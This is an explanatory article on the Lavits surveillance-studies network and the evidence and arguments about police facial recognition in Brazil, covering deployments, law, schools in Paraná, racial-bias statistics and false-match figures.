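# Lavits and the case against facial recognition in Brazilian policing

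## What is Lavits, and how do Brazilian police use facial recognition?

Lavits, the Latin American Network of Surveillance, Technology and Society Studies, brings together researchers and activists who study how governments and companies in the region watch people and collect data about them. Most of its organisers are Brazilian. Since 2018, police forces in Brazil have been adopting cameras that identify wanted people in a crowd by their faces, and several Lavits members study these systems. The network wants the law to ban facial recognition in public security (*segurança pública*), the Brazilian term for policing and keeping public order.

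### The network

Lavits grew out of a symposium on surveillance held in Curitiba, in southern Brazil, in March 2009. The organisers knew of no earlier meeting in Latin America on the subject. Firmino, Bruno and Kanashiro (2009) explained in *Apresentação* that the study of surveillance had developed in the global North, and that few people had tested its main ideas elsewhere. Latin America had its own history of long periods of authoritarian rule, which shaped the security services, and of monitoring and intervention by the United States.

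Firmino and Bruno write in *Building a Latin American Agenda for Studies on Surveillance, Technology, and Society* that Lavits's main purpose is exchange between researchers, activists and artists. People from Argentina, Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica contribute to the network, and the Ford Foundation has supported its work since 2015. Lavits also holds international symposiums, which it described in a 2017 call for papers as an arena for critical debate. The 2019 symposium met in Salvador, the capital of Bahia. Its theme was surveillance, gender and race, according to an announcement gus sent to a Tor Project mailing list (*LAVITS 2019*, 2019).

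Much of the research on facial recognition comes from university laboratories that belong to Lavits. Fernanda Bruno leads MediaLab.UFRJ at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. Rodrigo Firmino leads Jararaca, an urban technopolitics laboratory at the Pontifical Catholic University of Paraná (PUCPR) in Curitiba. Jararaca's members have studied the city's police camera network, the Muralha Digital ("digital wall").

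Lavits is a network, so a member's paper does not necessarily state its official position. *Olhares insurgentes* presents the conclusions of the eight researchers who ran workshops on facial recognition in the Maré favelas of Rio de Janeiro, including Pecini, Pio and Firmino, rather than those of Lavits. Firmino and Bruno, however, write on behalf of the network when they name a federal ban as its goal. Most of the national statistics come from CESeC, the Center for Studies on Security and Citizenship in Rio de Janeiro, whose project O Panóptico tracks facial recognition across the country.

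### From camera to police stop

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of stored face images, usually of people with open arrest warrants. *Reconhecimento Facial* (Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Its four authors are officers of Rio de Janeiro's Military Police, the state force that patrols the streets. They observed the system's control room and interviewed the managers.

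The software first finds a face in the camera image. It then turns the face into a list of numbers, which should be similar for two pictures of the same person. Early programs measured distances and angles between points such as the corners of the eyes. Neural networks, widely used from about 2012, made the method much more accurate. The software compares the list with those on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold the police have set, the system raises an alert.

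In Rio the threshold is 77 percent, which the Russian manufacturer, NTechLab, considers very high. The figure measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more people by mistake.

After the alert, an analyst in the control room compares the two photographs and, if they look alike, opens a case and radios the local battalion. Nearby officers receive a name, a location and a description of the person's clothes, beard, tattoos or glasses. When they find the person, they ask for identity documents and look the name up in a police app. If the app confirms an open warrant, they take the person to a police station; otherwise, they are supposed to let the person go at once.

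Watchlist photographs are often poor, and passers-by move, turn away or wear caps, so the software may produce a false match, an alert that names the wrong person. The analyst is supposed to catch these errors but works from the same poor images. Even when an alert identifies the right person, the warrant information may be wrong because the police databases are inconsistent with one another. Officers also often fail to find the person flagged, as happened in 753 of 1,312 cases in central Rio in 2024. The document check is the most reliable step, but it comes after the police have stopped someone.

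The same technology has a much easier task in one-to-one verification. A person claims an identity, and the software checks their face against a single stored photograph, as when a pensioner uses a phone to prove to the social security service that they are still alive. Live police use is a one-to-many search. Passers-by claim no identity, so the system checks each of them against the whole watchlist.

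That makes even rare errors add up. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons. If cameras scan 100,000 people against a watchlist of 10,000, they make a billion comparisons and produce about a thousand false matches. Real deployments reach this scale quickly. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, reports that in a ten-day pilot in Copacabana around Carnival 2019, 34 cameras captured 2,993,692 face images, and the system linked 2,465 of them to a database record. The accuracy figures vendors advertise are therefore a poor guide to how many alerts are correct.

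Brazilians often confuse facial recognition with an older police practice, photographic recognition (*reconhecimento fotográfico*), in which officers show a victim or witness an album of suspects. It uses no software and relies on human memory. In *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, a guide for lawyers by the campaign to ban facial recognition, Moreira (2022) calls photographic recognition one of the main causes of judicial error in Brazil and blames false memories, suggestion, weak rules and badly prepared officers. The justice ministry has since issued a national protocol for recognizing people in criminal procedures (Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública, *Portaria do Ministro nº 1122/2026*, 2026).

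The distinction matters for the evidence on errors, because a witness picking the wrong face from an album is not evidence about cameras. Police also use facial recognition on recorded footage rather than live. Moreira's guide gives the example of a 2019 robbery in the Federal District, after which police compared footage from inside a bus with photographs in their database.

### How far the systems have spread

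Bahia, in the northeast, was the first state where police used facial recognition. Ferreira and colleagues write that it began using the technology to search for people with open warrants in 2018. Rio de Janeiro followed at Carnival 2019. In July 2021 Bahia's governor announced that the project would expand from the city of Feira de Santana to 76 others, with 4,095 cameras. The expansion came under a R$665 million partnership with the telecoms operator Oi and the security company Avantia. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* recounts that the governor also hoped banks, shopping malls and condominiums would connect their own cameras.

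Federal money encouraged the spread of facial recognition. In October 2019 the Ministry of Justice issued Portaria 793, a ministerial ordinance, which needs no vote in Congress. It allows spending from the National Public Security Fund on video monitoring with facial recognition. The fund held more than R$1 billion in 2021 and almost R$2 billion in 2022 for all its purposes combined. The ordinance attached no transparency or accountability conditions to this use.

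O Panóptico's counts have risen. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* reported an early count of 195 projects, with at least one in every state. In May 2025 CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office (DPU) published a national survey. A slide summary, CESeC/DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), gives 337 active projects and 81 million people potentially under surveillance. Rodrigues (2025), covering the same survey for the public news agency Agência Brasil, gives 376 projects and almost 83 million people, about 40 percent of the population, as of April 2025. The lower figures are probably older.

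Pecini and colleagues cite a later 2025 count of 408 projects and 87 million people. The highest count so far is 442 projects, also with 87 million people, which CESeC's coordinator, Nunes, presented to the Chamber of Deputies in September 2025 in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*.

Projeto Panóptico's *Metodologia de monitoramento* counts a project as active if it is in use, in testing, in occasional use (at festivals, for instance) or still out to tender, so some "active" projects have no working camera yet. The population figure is the total census population of all municipalities where a street project is in use or in testing, with each municipality counted once. This means that 87 million people live in municipalities with such cameras, but it is unknown how many of them have walked past one. The method may explain why the population figure did not change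 while the number of projects grew, since a second project in the same city adds nobody to the total.

The number of projects also doesn't show their size. A single stadium can be one project, and so can Smart Sampa, the city of São Paulo's system, which has more than 30,000 cameras according to regional figures collected in *Portaria MJSP nº961/2025 e o reconhecimento facial no Brasil* (Lannes and Furuya, 2025). Spending is even harder to determine. Rodrigues reports at least R$160 million in public investment, based on information from 23 of the 27 states and the Federal District, but Bahia's 2021 partnership alone was worth four times as much, so the two figures must measure different things.

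Expansion has continued in 2026. In June, Farias (2026) reported in *Prefeitura de SP lança helicóptero com câmera para reconhecimento facial* that a São Paulo city helicopter will feed images into Smart Sampa. The Military Police are installing 77 facial recognition cameras for New Year's Eve in Copacabana, according to DOL's *Réveillon em Copacabana terá 77 câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026).

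### What the law requires

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD of 2018, classes biometric data, such as face images, as sensitive and protects them more strictly than ordinary personal data. But its Article 4 exempts data processing done only for public security, national defence, state security or the investigation and repression of crime. The article leaves these fields to a separate law, which must be proportionate and respect due process. Congress had not passed such a law when CESeC and the DPU published their survey in May 2025. Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara pode votar projeto sobre reconhecimento facial na próxima semana* (2026) reported that a facial recognition bill was on the Chamber's agenda in July 2026.

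Despite the exemption, the data protection authority, the ANPD, must issue opinions or recommendations on such processing and ask the responsible bodies for impact assessments. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* concludes that police need an assessment whenever they use the technology, but that practice falls far short of this.

A second ordinance, Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Portaria MJSP nº 961, de 24 de junho de 2025* (2025), now fills part of the gap. It applies to the federal police forces and two national secretariats, but to states and cities only in projects that use money from the National Public Security Fund or the National Penitentiary Fund. This is a large limitation, because states and cities run most of the street cameras. São Paulo's city hall, for example, pays about R$9.8 million a month for Smart Sampa, and the ordinance does not cover a system that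 a city funds entirely itself.

For those it does cover, Article 11 prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with five exceptions:

- a criminal investigation or trial, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable signs of guilt, no other means of proof and an offence that is not minor;
- the search for crime victims or missing people, or a grave and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
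- a crime in progress that carries a maximum sentence of more than two years, with immediate notice to a judge;
- the recapture of escaped defendants or prisoners;
- the execution of arrest warrants, and of court orders that keep a person away from certain places.

The fifth exception covers finding people with warrants, the main use of live facial recognition by Brazilian police, and requires no authorisation beyond the warrant. To find one person, a camera has to scan the face of everyone who passes. A police force could therefore run a permanent system like Rio's and stay within the rule. Another clause requires a formal justification and a prior study of negative impacts for uses of AI outside the five cases. Lannes and Furuya read this as permission for other real-time uses, which would weaken the prohibition further, though the clause could also refer to other kinds of AI.

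The ordinance's remaining duties are mostly administrative. Officers must review the software's result where fundamental rights are at risk. A log must record the user's name and taxpayer number, the IP address, the time and the type of operation for each access. Agencies must control access, carry out periodic audits and make their contracts transparent. The ordinance sets no minimum similarity score and does not require anyone to publish the number of false matches.

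Lannes and Furuya conclude that existing projects do not comply. They cite a 2024 CESeC study of 50 projects, in which 55 percent of the responses to information requests did not name the software supplier and 47.5 percent gave no cost. The Civil Police of Amapá denied using facial recognition, although official websites had publicised arrests made with it. The study came out before the ordinance, so it cannot show that anyone broke the new rules, but it does show how much would have to change. Secrecy has persisted in Rio, where the Military Police refused to disclose the number of cameras in each neighbourhood, saying this could endanger public security and the equipment. In November 2026, The Brazilian Report's *São Paulo left the keys to surveillance network lying around* concluded that the city had adopted mass facial recognition faster than it learned to protect the data.

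## What have Lavits researchers found and argued?

The fullest case made in Lavits's name is a short talk that Fernanda Bruno and Rodrigo Firmino gave on October 11, 2023 at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, in a session the network organised. Their slides, *The technopolitics of face-recognition technology in Brazil* (2023), listed six arguments for a ban: structural problems; disproportionality; the racist structure of the Brazilian state; a lack of data justifying the technology; cost and past underuse of surveillance equipment; and a move "from repair to reparations".

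The slides consist of headings and pictures. The forum's page on the session, IGF's *The technopolitics of face recognition technology* (2023), contains the proposal and a report of the conclusions but does not go through the six points. The reasoning behind those points has to come from the members' other writings and, in places, from inference.

### The six arguments

"Structural problems" probably means defects in the technology itself. The session proposal attributes algorithmic racism mainly to inaccurate systems and databases. Algorithmic racism is the researcher Tarcízio Silva's term for the way automated classification adds to existing racial inequality and makes it harder to see. But the heading could also cover more than technical defects. At a 2024 workshop, Júlia Abad, who wrote up the Kyoto session, spoke on "structural problems" after a colleague had covered the technical limits.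 Pecini and colleagues, who describe that workshop, complain that Brazil has no common rules for installing the cameras. They also write that until recently the algorithms were right about 10 times in 100. Their source dates from 2020, so the figure is a poor guide to the software police use now.

The speakers presented Curitiba's Muralha Digital as an example of disproportionality. In their proposal, they describe identifying people in public as constant, systematic and indiscriminate, and warn that it makes streets hostile to meetings and protests. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), the alliance of digital-rights groups that runs the campaign for a ban, similarly argues that people feel less free to speak when they know a camera can identify them. The 2019 pilot in Copacabana shows how large such searches can be.

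Aresta (2025), who writes favourably of the police's role in Muralha Digital, describes a more targeted system. Military Police statisticians mapped the areas of Curitiba with the most crime, and the city then put cameras and number-plate readers there and on the roads out of town. This partly answers the objection by limiting the places watched, though each camera still scans everyone who passes.

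Bruno and Firmino pointed to the prisons as evidence of the racist structure of the Brazilian state. They said that Brazil has more than 900,000 prisoners, the third most in the world, and that 45 percent of them are temporary detainees. They also showed Silva's timeline of cases, which includes the figure that 90.5 percent of people arrested through facial recognition were Black. The implied reasoning is that using cameras to find people with warrants reproduces any bias in how police and courts issue those warrants.

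Rodolfo Avelino, a professor at the São Paulo business school Insper and a member of Lavits's advisory council, said in an August 2022 article by Ernesto Yoshida for the school that even a perfectly accurate system would have an unjust racial impact, because the largest face databases come from cameras in poor outlying neighbourhoods and on buses and metros. This fits Brazilian policing only in part, because police normally draw their watchlists from arrest warrants, not street footage. Still, where a city puts its cameras determines whose faces it searches. Avelino also warned about leaks, since people can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password.

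Pecini and colleagues write that there are no official results on how well the cameras work, or on whether crime falls where cities install them. Police commonly cite secrecy when asked for this information. The researchers are therefore planning a public dashboard for Curitiba and Rio de Janeiro, which will compare police records of crime with the spread of cameras and the money spent on them. Until someone has done this work, the lack of data is a reason for a government to show a benefit before it scans everyone, but it doesn't establish that the cameras fail.

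Bruno and Firmino gave no example on their slide about costs and underuse. They presumably meant that Brazilian governments have bought surveillance equipment before and left much of it unused. The members' work in Curitiba includes cost figures, and the Paraná schools have since become an example of underuse.

"From repair to reparations" is the least clear heading. "Repair" may mean fixing biased software, for instance by training it on more Black faces, and "reparations" may mean making amends to people the police have harmed. Pecini and colleagues object that people get no reparation after a mistaken arrest, so the heading could be a practical demand for compensation. But "reparations" is also used in the debate over what Brazil owes the descendants of enslaved people, and the speakers may have had that in mind.

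They concluded that the dispute goes beyond banning a faulty technology. They wanted to challenge what the session report calls the "unfair, racist structure of surveillance, monitoring and repression systems in Brazil". A slide accompanying this conclusion carried the protest slogan "Stop killing us; Justice for Jacarezinho", after the Rio favela where a police raid in May 2021 left 28 people dead.

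Good evidence that the cameras reduce crime would weaken the argument from missing data, and cheaper contracts would weaken the argument from cost, but neither would address the claim about whom the police stop and imprison. A defender of the cameras could reply that this claim applies equally to any tool that helps police carry out warrants, including an ordinary computer search of someone's name. The best answer is that the cameras are disproportionate because, unlike a name search, they require the police to check everyone on the street.

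### Curitiba's digital wall

The discussion in Kyoto covered who builds and profits from facial recognition projects, which is the main question in the members' research at home on Muralha Digital.

Firmino and Carolina Israel, a geographer at the Federal University of Paraná who sits on Lavits's advisory council, described the system in a 2024 article for the news outlet Brasil de Fato. Drawing on the city's website, they list surveillance cameras, facial recognition, thermal monitoring, body cameras for the municipal guard, panic buttons for schools and for women under police protection, and a control centre. The city also monitors the roads in and out, which it calls a security ring. In May 2025 Firmino said the system had more than 2,000 cameras.

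Mayor Rafael Greca officially opened Muralha Digital in 2021. In his speech, he called it a structure "that does not sleep" and presented it as a contribution by Curitiba, a "smart city", to the safety of the surrounding region. Aresta says the project started in 2018, which is compatible with the 2021 opening because the city was already paying to set up the system in 2020.

The city rents the security package through the Instituto das Cidades Inteligentes (ICI), a private non-profit organisation with unusually close ties to city hall. Israel and Firmino recount that in 1997 the city passed a law that lets it hire such organisations without competitive bidding. A year later it created the ICI, housed it in a municipal building and lent it civil servants as its first staff. The institute now processes almost all of the city's data, including health and education records. Between 2020 and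 2023 the city spent more than R$800 million on contracts with it.

Muralha Digital accounts for a small part of that sum. The city's transparency portal lists contracts for about R$9.5 million in 2020 to set it up and R$7.5 million in 2022 to maintain it. Firmino has called the contracts almost impossible to examine. The totals are public, so the difficulty is presumably in finding out what the money buys and on what terms. Without a competing bid, there is also little to compare the price with. Israel and Firmino cite a report by the local newspaper Plural that the ICI's body cameras cost four times as much as those in similar contracts elsewhere.

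In February 2024 the city opened a larger platform, the Hipervisor, which took in Muralha Digital's data. A private company provides its software by subscription, and setting it up cost R$4.9 million. Israel and Firmino fear that the city will have to keep renewing the contract and that a business will gain access to public data. They do not report any misuse.

In *Building a Digital Wall*, Pereira, Israel, Firmino, Abad and Henrique Kramer (2025) use ideas from the Brazilian geographer Milton Santos to explain why voters and politicians accepted the expense. Santos contrasted the "fable" of globalization, the attractive story told about it, with its "perversity", the way it works in practice. In Curitiba the fable is the smart city, where more data means better government. They find that the project combined this story with the fear of violence, and that the story secured public money and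 legitimacy for surveillance. The perversities include the partnerships with private business. Curitiba also uses the wall, a policing project, to advertise the city.

This research is strongest on procurement and political marketing, and it does not measure how often the cameras misidentify people. Curitiba is not an isolated case. Ramiro and Cruz (2023), in *The grey-zones of public-private surveillance*, found that Brazilian cities commonly leave biometric surveillance to private companies and that these partnerships often lack transparency.

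Better contracts might answer such complaints without a ban. Israel and Firmino say they do not reject all urban technology. They would like public universities to develop city systems, with algorithms open to audit and residents taking part in the decision. But that proposal concerns digital city management in general and does not resolve the objections to police use of facial recognition.

### Facial recognition in Paraná's schools

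In Kyoto, Bruno and Firmino also discussed what they called the naturalization of facial recognition. They argued that people come to accept surveillance when it enters daily life without public scrutiny. Their example was the state schools of Paraná, more than 1,600 of which were using the technology to take attendance.

*Reconhecimento facial nas escolas públicas do Paraná* (Israel, Firmino and colleagues, 2023) reports on a newly completed year-long study of the programme. Three of its five authors had ties to Lavits, including one who held a grant from the network. The team collected anonymous accounts from teachers, read the tender documents and the state's answers to legislators, and interviewed the education department and Celepar, the state's information technology company.

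School staff first used their own phones to photograph each student from the front and both sides. To take attendance, a teacher photographs the class with an app. The picture goes to Celepar and then to the contractor, Valid, whose system compares the faces with the enrolment photos. Students it recognises count as present. The department justified this mainly by promising that it would take 80 percent less time than a traditional roll call.

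The education department introduced the system through its own resolutions, without a vote in the state assembly, which supports the complaint about quiet adoption. A resolution in July 2021 started a pilot, and another in May 2023 made the technology compulsory for teachers. By then 1,667 schools had it, and the department said teachers used it in 51 percent of lessons, excluding those where it was unnecessary or unworkable. The teachers' union, APP-Sindicato, said nobody had consulted its members.

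Besides recording attendance, the software specified in the tender had to estimate each student's gender, age and emotions, and detect smiles, open mouths and closed eyes. Valid asked whether it could leave some of this out, since identification did not require it. Celepar refused, citing the department's interest in future statistical analysis. The report also includes accounts of an experiment with emotion recognition through classroom cameras. The speakers in Kyoto said that schools run jointly with the military were detecting facial expressions.

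Israel and colleagues found the consent forms defective. Brazil's data protection law requires specific, separate consent for biometric data. When legislators asked for the form, the department supplied a general release for the use of students' images, which parents had to sign to enrol a child. The release did not mention biometrics and allowed uses "for any and all purposes", including advertising. The researchers later received a different form. A guide for teachers then gave two incompatible defences: that parents had consented at enrolment, and that the state needed no consent because the law makes exceptions for public policy and public security.

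That second defence matters for policing because an education department was using the exemption that covers police cameras to justify a school register. The later consent form also allowed the department to share students' data and images with the public security system "when necessary". This links schools to the police more directly than a change in public attitudes would. The researchers do not report that any sharing took place.

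The department disputed parts of the report, and Israel and colleagues attached its full reply but said it did not change their findings. Teachers have mostly had bad experiences with the system. In a union survey, more than 80 percent called it worse than a manual roll call, though the union already opposed it. By September 2023 teachers said they could take attendance by hand again, despite the rule.

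Independent testing has since partly supported the teachers. Schmidt and Coelho (2026), in *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad*, cite a 2025 study by researchers at São Paulo State University, who tested the system in one Paraná school. Its accuracy averaged 91.1 percent, below the 95 percent the contract required, and taking attendance took two minutes instead of the promised 30 seconds. A false absence could in theory cost a poor family its welfare payments, which depend on school attendance, but Schmidt and Coelho found no confirmed case. The department told them that teachers can correct the register, that use is optional and that students may opt out.

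Paraná's public prosecutors sued the state, Celepar and Valid in April 2025. A month later, a judge declined to suspend the system, seeing no concrete evidence of imminent harm. But in *Despacho Decisório nº 2/2026/SFI* (2026), signed on August 4, 2026, the data protection agency (ANPD) ordered Paraná to immediately stop using facial recognition for attendance and sent the case to its sanctions office.

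The agency's reasons are close to those of Israel and colleagues. According to SC Media's *Brazil’s data authority orders halt to facial recognition in Paraná schools* (2026), the agency found no adequate legal basis for the system and considered it unnecessary and disproportionate because less invasive methods exist. The programme involved about a million students. In December, Queiroz (2026) reported in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* that the agency had found five irregularities, including obstruction of its inspection, and that the state had not proved any benefit.

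The members cannot claim sole credit for the decision, since the agency's file began with a request from a person whose data was at stake. The decision also gives little direct help against police cameras, because the public security exemption limits what the ANPD can do about police use. The agency could suspend a school register because ordinary data protection law covers it.

The Paraná research shows that a state can put facial recognition into more than a thousand schools with little debate. It doesn't measure whether the technology becomes naturalized, so that students who grow up with it are more willing to accept police use of it.

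### The workshops in Maré

In 2024 several of the same researchers took the subject to Maré, a heavily policed group of 16 favelas in the north of Rio de Janeiro. It has about 140,000 residents, 62.1 percent of whom describe themselves as Black or brown. The local organisation data_labe holds Criptofunk there, a free event that uses funk, the music of Rio's favelas, to make privacy and digital rights accessible. Lavits supported the 2024 edition, and three university laboratories with members in the network ran activities with data_labe.

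For an installation called "Bota a cara" (roughly, "show your face"), Pecini and Rubia Sehnem adapted software from Microsoft, Google and Meta that analyses facial expressions. The software ran offline on the project's own computers, and the team deleted each image right afterwards. Visitors stood in front of a camera and watched the programs mark points on their face and estimate their emotions, age and gender. A printed report also included an estimate of their ethnicity. They tested the programs by changing expression, covering part of their face or moving further away. Pecini and colleagues report that the software gave different readings of the same expression on different skin tones and tended to classify people as male.

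About 20 people joined a debate held with the campaign for a ban. After short talks on how the algorithms work and on racism, they split into four groups to discuss news stories about wrongful arrests, football stadiums and the Paraná schools. Another workshop taught make-up patterns meant to confuse the software, and outside, artists painted a mural about surveillance.

Pietra Bizerril interviewed some of the visitors. One, a Black non-binary person, said the programs detected more sadness in Black people and labelled their happiness as neutral. The team invited people who had shown the most interest or had come up to talk, rather than choosing interviewees at random. The researchers also mention poor lighting and unstable detection, either of which could have distorted the readings, and they give no count of errors by skin colour.

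Even a careful count of the installation's errors would not have shown how often police cameras make mistakes. The installation classified faces by expression and type of person, while police systems match faces, and software can be bad at one of these tasks and good at the other.

The workshops are more useful as evidence of how people think about the technology. Visitors sometimes described facial recognition at gyms and apartment entrances as normal, and at other times spoke of the technology with distrust. Some hesitated to show their faces to the camera until the team explained that it would keep no images. These reactions are relevant to the argument about naturalization, though they come from people who chose to attend an event about digital privacy.

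## How strong is the evidence of racial bias and wrongful arrests?

In Kyoto, Bruno and Firmino presented a statistic from 2019 that 90.5 percent of people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were Black. It comes from the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of research groups that monitors policing in several states. It measures the racial makeup of those arrested, not how often the software is wrong. The most detailed figures on errors come from São Paulo's city government, and they start only in late 2024.

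### The 90.5 percent figure

No official data on these arrests existed in 2019, so the Rede's researchers collected reports from the press and from the police forces' own channels. They found 151 arrests in four states between March and October. Nunes, who helped coordinate the network, told Brasil de Fato that Bahia accounted for 51.7 percent of them and Rio de Janeiro for 37.1 percent. The rest were in Santa Catarina and Paraíba.

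The researchers knew the race of only some of the people arrested, from records that mentioned it or from pictures, as Alex Hercog and Paulo Victor Melo made clear in an article for Brasil de Fato that year. The Rio Times' *Under growing criticism facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil* puts the number of such cases at 42. The 90.5 percent figure therefore means 38 of 42 people, and the race of the other 109 is unknown. The Rio Times article also wrongly describes all 151 as arrested "without reason". The survey counted arrests, most of which may have been lawful.

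The 42 are the cases in which someone recorded a person's race or released a picture. The police may do this more for some people than for others, so the 42 may not be representative. If they were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between 78 and 96 percent.

Nunes's team also counted arrests for the whole of 2019 and found 184. Rápido no Ar reports that over 90 percent were of Black people, but does not say in how many cases the person's race was known. The two counts overlap, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

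The racial makeup of the four states explains part of the result. In the 2022 census, about 80 percent of Bahia's residents described themselves as Black or brown, as did about 58 percent of Rio's. If arrests had matched each state's population, roughly two thirds of the people arrested would have been Black. Black people also make up nearly 70 percent of Brazil's prisoners, so they are probably a similar majority of people with arrest warrants. Nunes told Brasil de Fato that 63 percent of the people police stop in Rio are Black. The 90.5 percent figure is higher than all of these, but the sample is too small and irregular to show how much the cameras add to the existing inequality.

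The location of the cameras also matters. In 2019 they were mostly in busy places such as Copacabana, the area around the Maracanã stadium, and Salvador's metro stations and bus terminals, rather than in poor outlying districts. That may have changed, since Brasil de Fato reports that a 2022 document shows Rio's Military Police cited violence in the Jacarezinho favela to justify installing more cameras, starting there.

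The figure supports the claim that police used the technology mainly to arrest Black people in its first year. It can't show that the software misidentifies Black people more often, because a racially unequal list of warrants could produce the same result. The figure is therefore more relevant to Lavits's argument about the structure of the state than to the argument about faulty technology.

People still quote the figure without these limits. Another article in Brasil de Fato applies it to all 151 people, and Bonde's *Levantamento aponta que 90% dos presos por reconhecimento facial são negros* (November 2026) gives no date for it.

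Newer data for São Paulo come from the city government's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*, its second report on Smart Sampa, which covers 1,198 arrests between May and November 2025. The warrants recorded the colour of 606 of the people arrested, of whom 58 percent were Black or brown, down from 61 percent in the previous six months. About 43 percent of the city's residents described themselves as Black or brown in the 2022 census, so Black and brown people are overrepresented here too, though by much less than the national figure suggests. Colour is missing for about half of the people in the second report, so the true share could be considerably higher or lower.

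### Does the software make more mistakes with Black faces?

Campaigners and journalists often cite Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested whether programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men's faces from women's, using 1,270 faces from three African and three Nordic countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Brazilian news reports usually misdescribe these errors as failures to identify people. The study remains important in the history of the debate, but its percentages are not error rates for police cameras.

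A more relevant test comes from NIST, the US standards institute. Rodrigues and Bonde both cite its 2019 finding that some algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. That finding came mainly from one-to-one verification. In the one-to-many searches that police use, NIST found that many algorithms produced more false matches for Black women, but some of the most accurate ones showed little difference between groups.

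A gap of this size would matter in a crowd. If equal numbers of Black and white people passed a camera, and the software were ten times as likely to wrongly flag a Black person as a white person, ten of every eleven people it wrongly flagged would be Black.

The best algorithms have become much more accurate in NIST's tests since 2019, so the old ratios and error rates should not be applied to software that police buy now. But many of the test images are posed photographs, so good results don't establish how the software performs in police use. Nunes told the Chamber of Deputies in 2025 that studies from that year still found bias, but he did not name the studies in his slides. The evidence lacks a test of the systems Brazilian police use, on their own cameras, with results for each skin colour.

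### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even software without racial bias can produce mostly false alerts, because very few of the people who pass a camera are wanted. For example, 1,000,000 people might walk past, of whom 100 are wanted. If the software detects 90 percent of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it produces 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 8 percent of its alerts are then correct, even though it classifies about 99.9 percent of passers-by correctly.

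If the software wrongly flagged only 0.001 percent of the others, there would still be 90 correct alerts but only about 10 false ones, so about 90 percent of alerts would be correct. The result also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. With 10 instead of 100, the same error rates would produce 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones.

A police trial in Australia shows how much an error rate depends on what the errors are measured against. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* reported in November 2026 that cameras scanned 1.38 million faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. Those errors amounted to 0.00065 percent of faces but 3.08 percent of alerts, and the second rate is the one that matters to a person police have just stopped.

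Critics' most cited Brazilian example is a 2019 street festival in Feira de Santana, Bahia. Hercog and Melo write in Brasil de Fato that the facial recognition system captured more than 1.3 million faces and raised 903 alerts. Police served 18 warrants and arrested 15 people. More than 96 percent of the alerts therefore led to no police action.

Some of the 96 percent of alerts without a result may have been correct matches. Officers may have failed to find a wanted person in the crowd, as often happened in central Rio in 2024. Cameras may have flagged the same person several times, or an analyst may have found that a warrant was no longer valid. If every alert without a result was a false match, the software wrongly flagged about 0.07 percent of the faces it captured. The true rate was probably lower, but the published numbers don't show by how much.

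### People stopped by mistake

In April 2024 military police removed João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer, from the stands of a stadium in Aracaju during the final of the Sergipe state championship. They took him to a room, searched him roughly and questioned him. They didn't tell him that the facial recognition system had confused him with a fugitive until they had checked his documents. Rodrigues recounts that the state government suspended police use of the technology after Bastos complained on social media.

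Demarest's *Ainda sem regulacao estados prendem centenas de pessoas utilizando reconhecimento facial* (2024) records two mistaken arrests in Sergipe, which had reported only eight detentions with the technology. INCLO (2025), an international network of civil liberties organisations, describes a Black woman whom police stopped more than once at a festival in Aracaju, the state capital. Brasil de Fato reports that police in Rio stopped a man at Bonsucesso station and then accepted that he was not the person they wanted.

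Most people in these cases were released within hours, but a Black man in Bahia spent 26 days in custody in 2023. His case shows that the later checks, on the street and at the police station, do not always correct an error quickly.

CESeC found 24 cases of facial recognition failures between 2019 and April 2025. The count covers only cases that became known, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate. It is certainly incomplete, because São Paulo alone has since admitted to more than 24 false matches in a single year.

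The city's figures come from the second report and from the Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência*, which covers the previous six months. Both count the outcomes of stops that guards made because of an alert.

| Result | Nov 2024 to May 2025 | May to Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Arrested | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 |
| Taken to a police station and released: outdated warrant | 53 | 88 |
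| Taken to a police station and released: error in the records | 6 | 5 |
| Taken to a police station and released: false match | 23 | 36 |

Over the year, 59 people, or 2.3 percent of those stopped, went to a police station because of a false match. Some of the 18 people released on the spot may also have been false matches. According to the first report, these cases involved poor reference photographs, identical twins, siblings, and strangers who looked alike. Some people weren't carrying a valid identity document, so guards took them in for the police to check their identity, for example by their fingerprints. Going out without a document therefore raises the risk of being taken to a police station.

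The city states that nobody was arrested because of a recognition error. This is true only if "arrested" means formally arrested after the police have checked the person's identity, since the 59 people were still held for a time.

After the first report, the Prefeitura de São Paulo raised its similarity threshold from 90 to 92 percent, and it credits the change with significantly reducing false positives. But the number of people taken in because of a false match rose from 23 to 36, and their share of all stops rose from 1.8 to 2.7 percent. The change may still have helped, because the network grew from 21,310 cameras in November 2024 to 40,000 in September 2025 and the system probably scanned many more faces. Without knowing how many, we cannot tell whether the software became more or less accurate.

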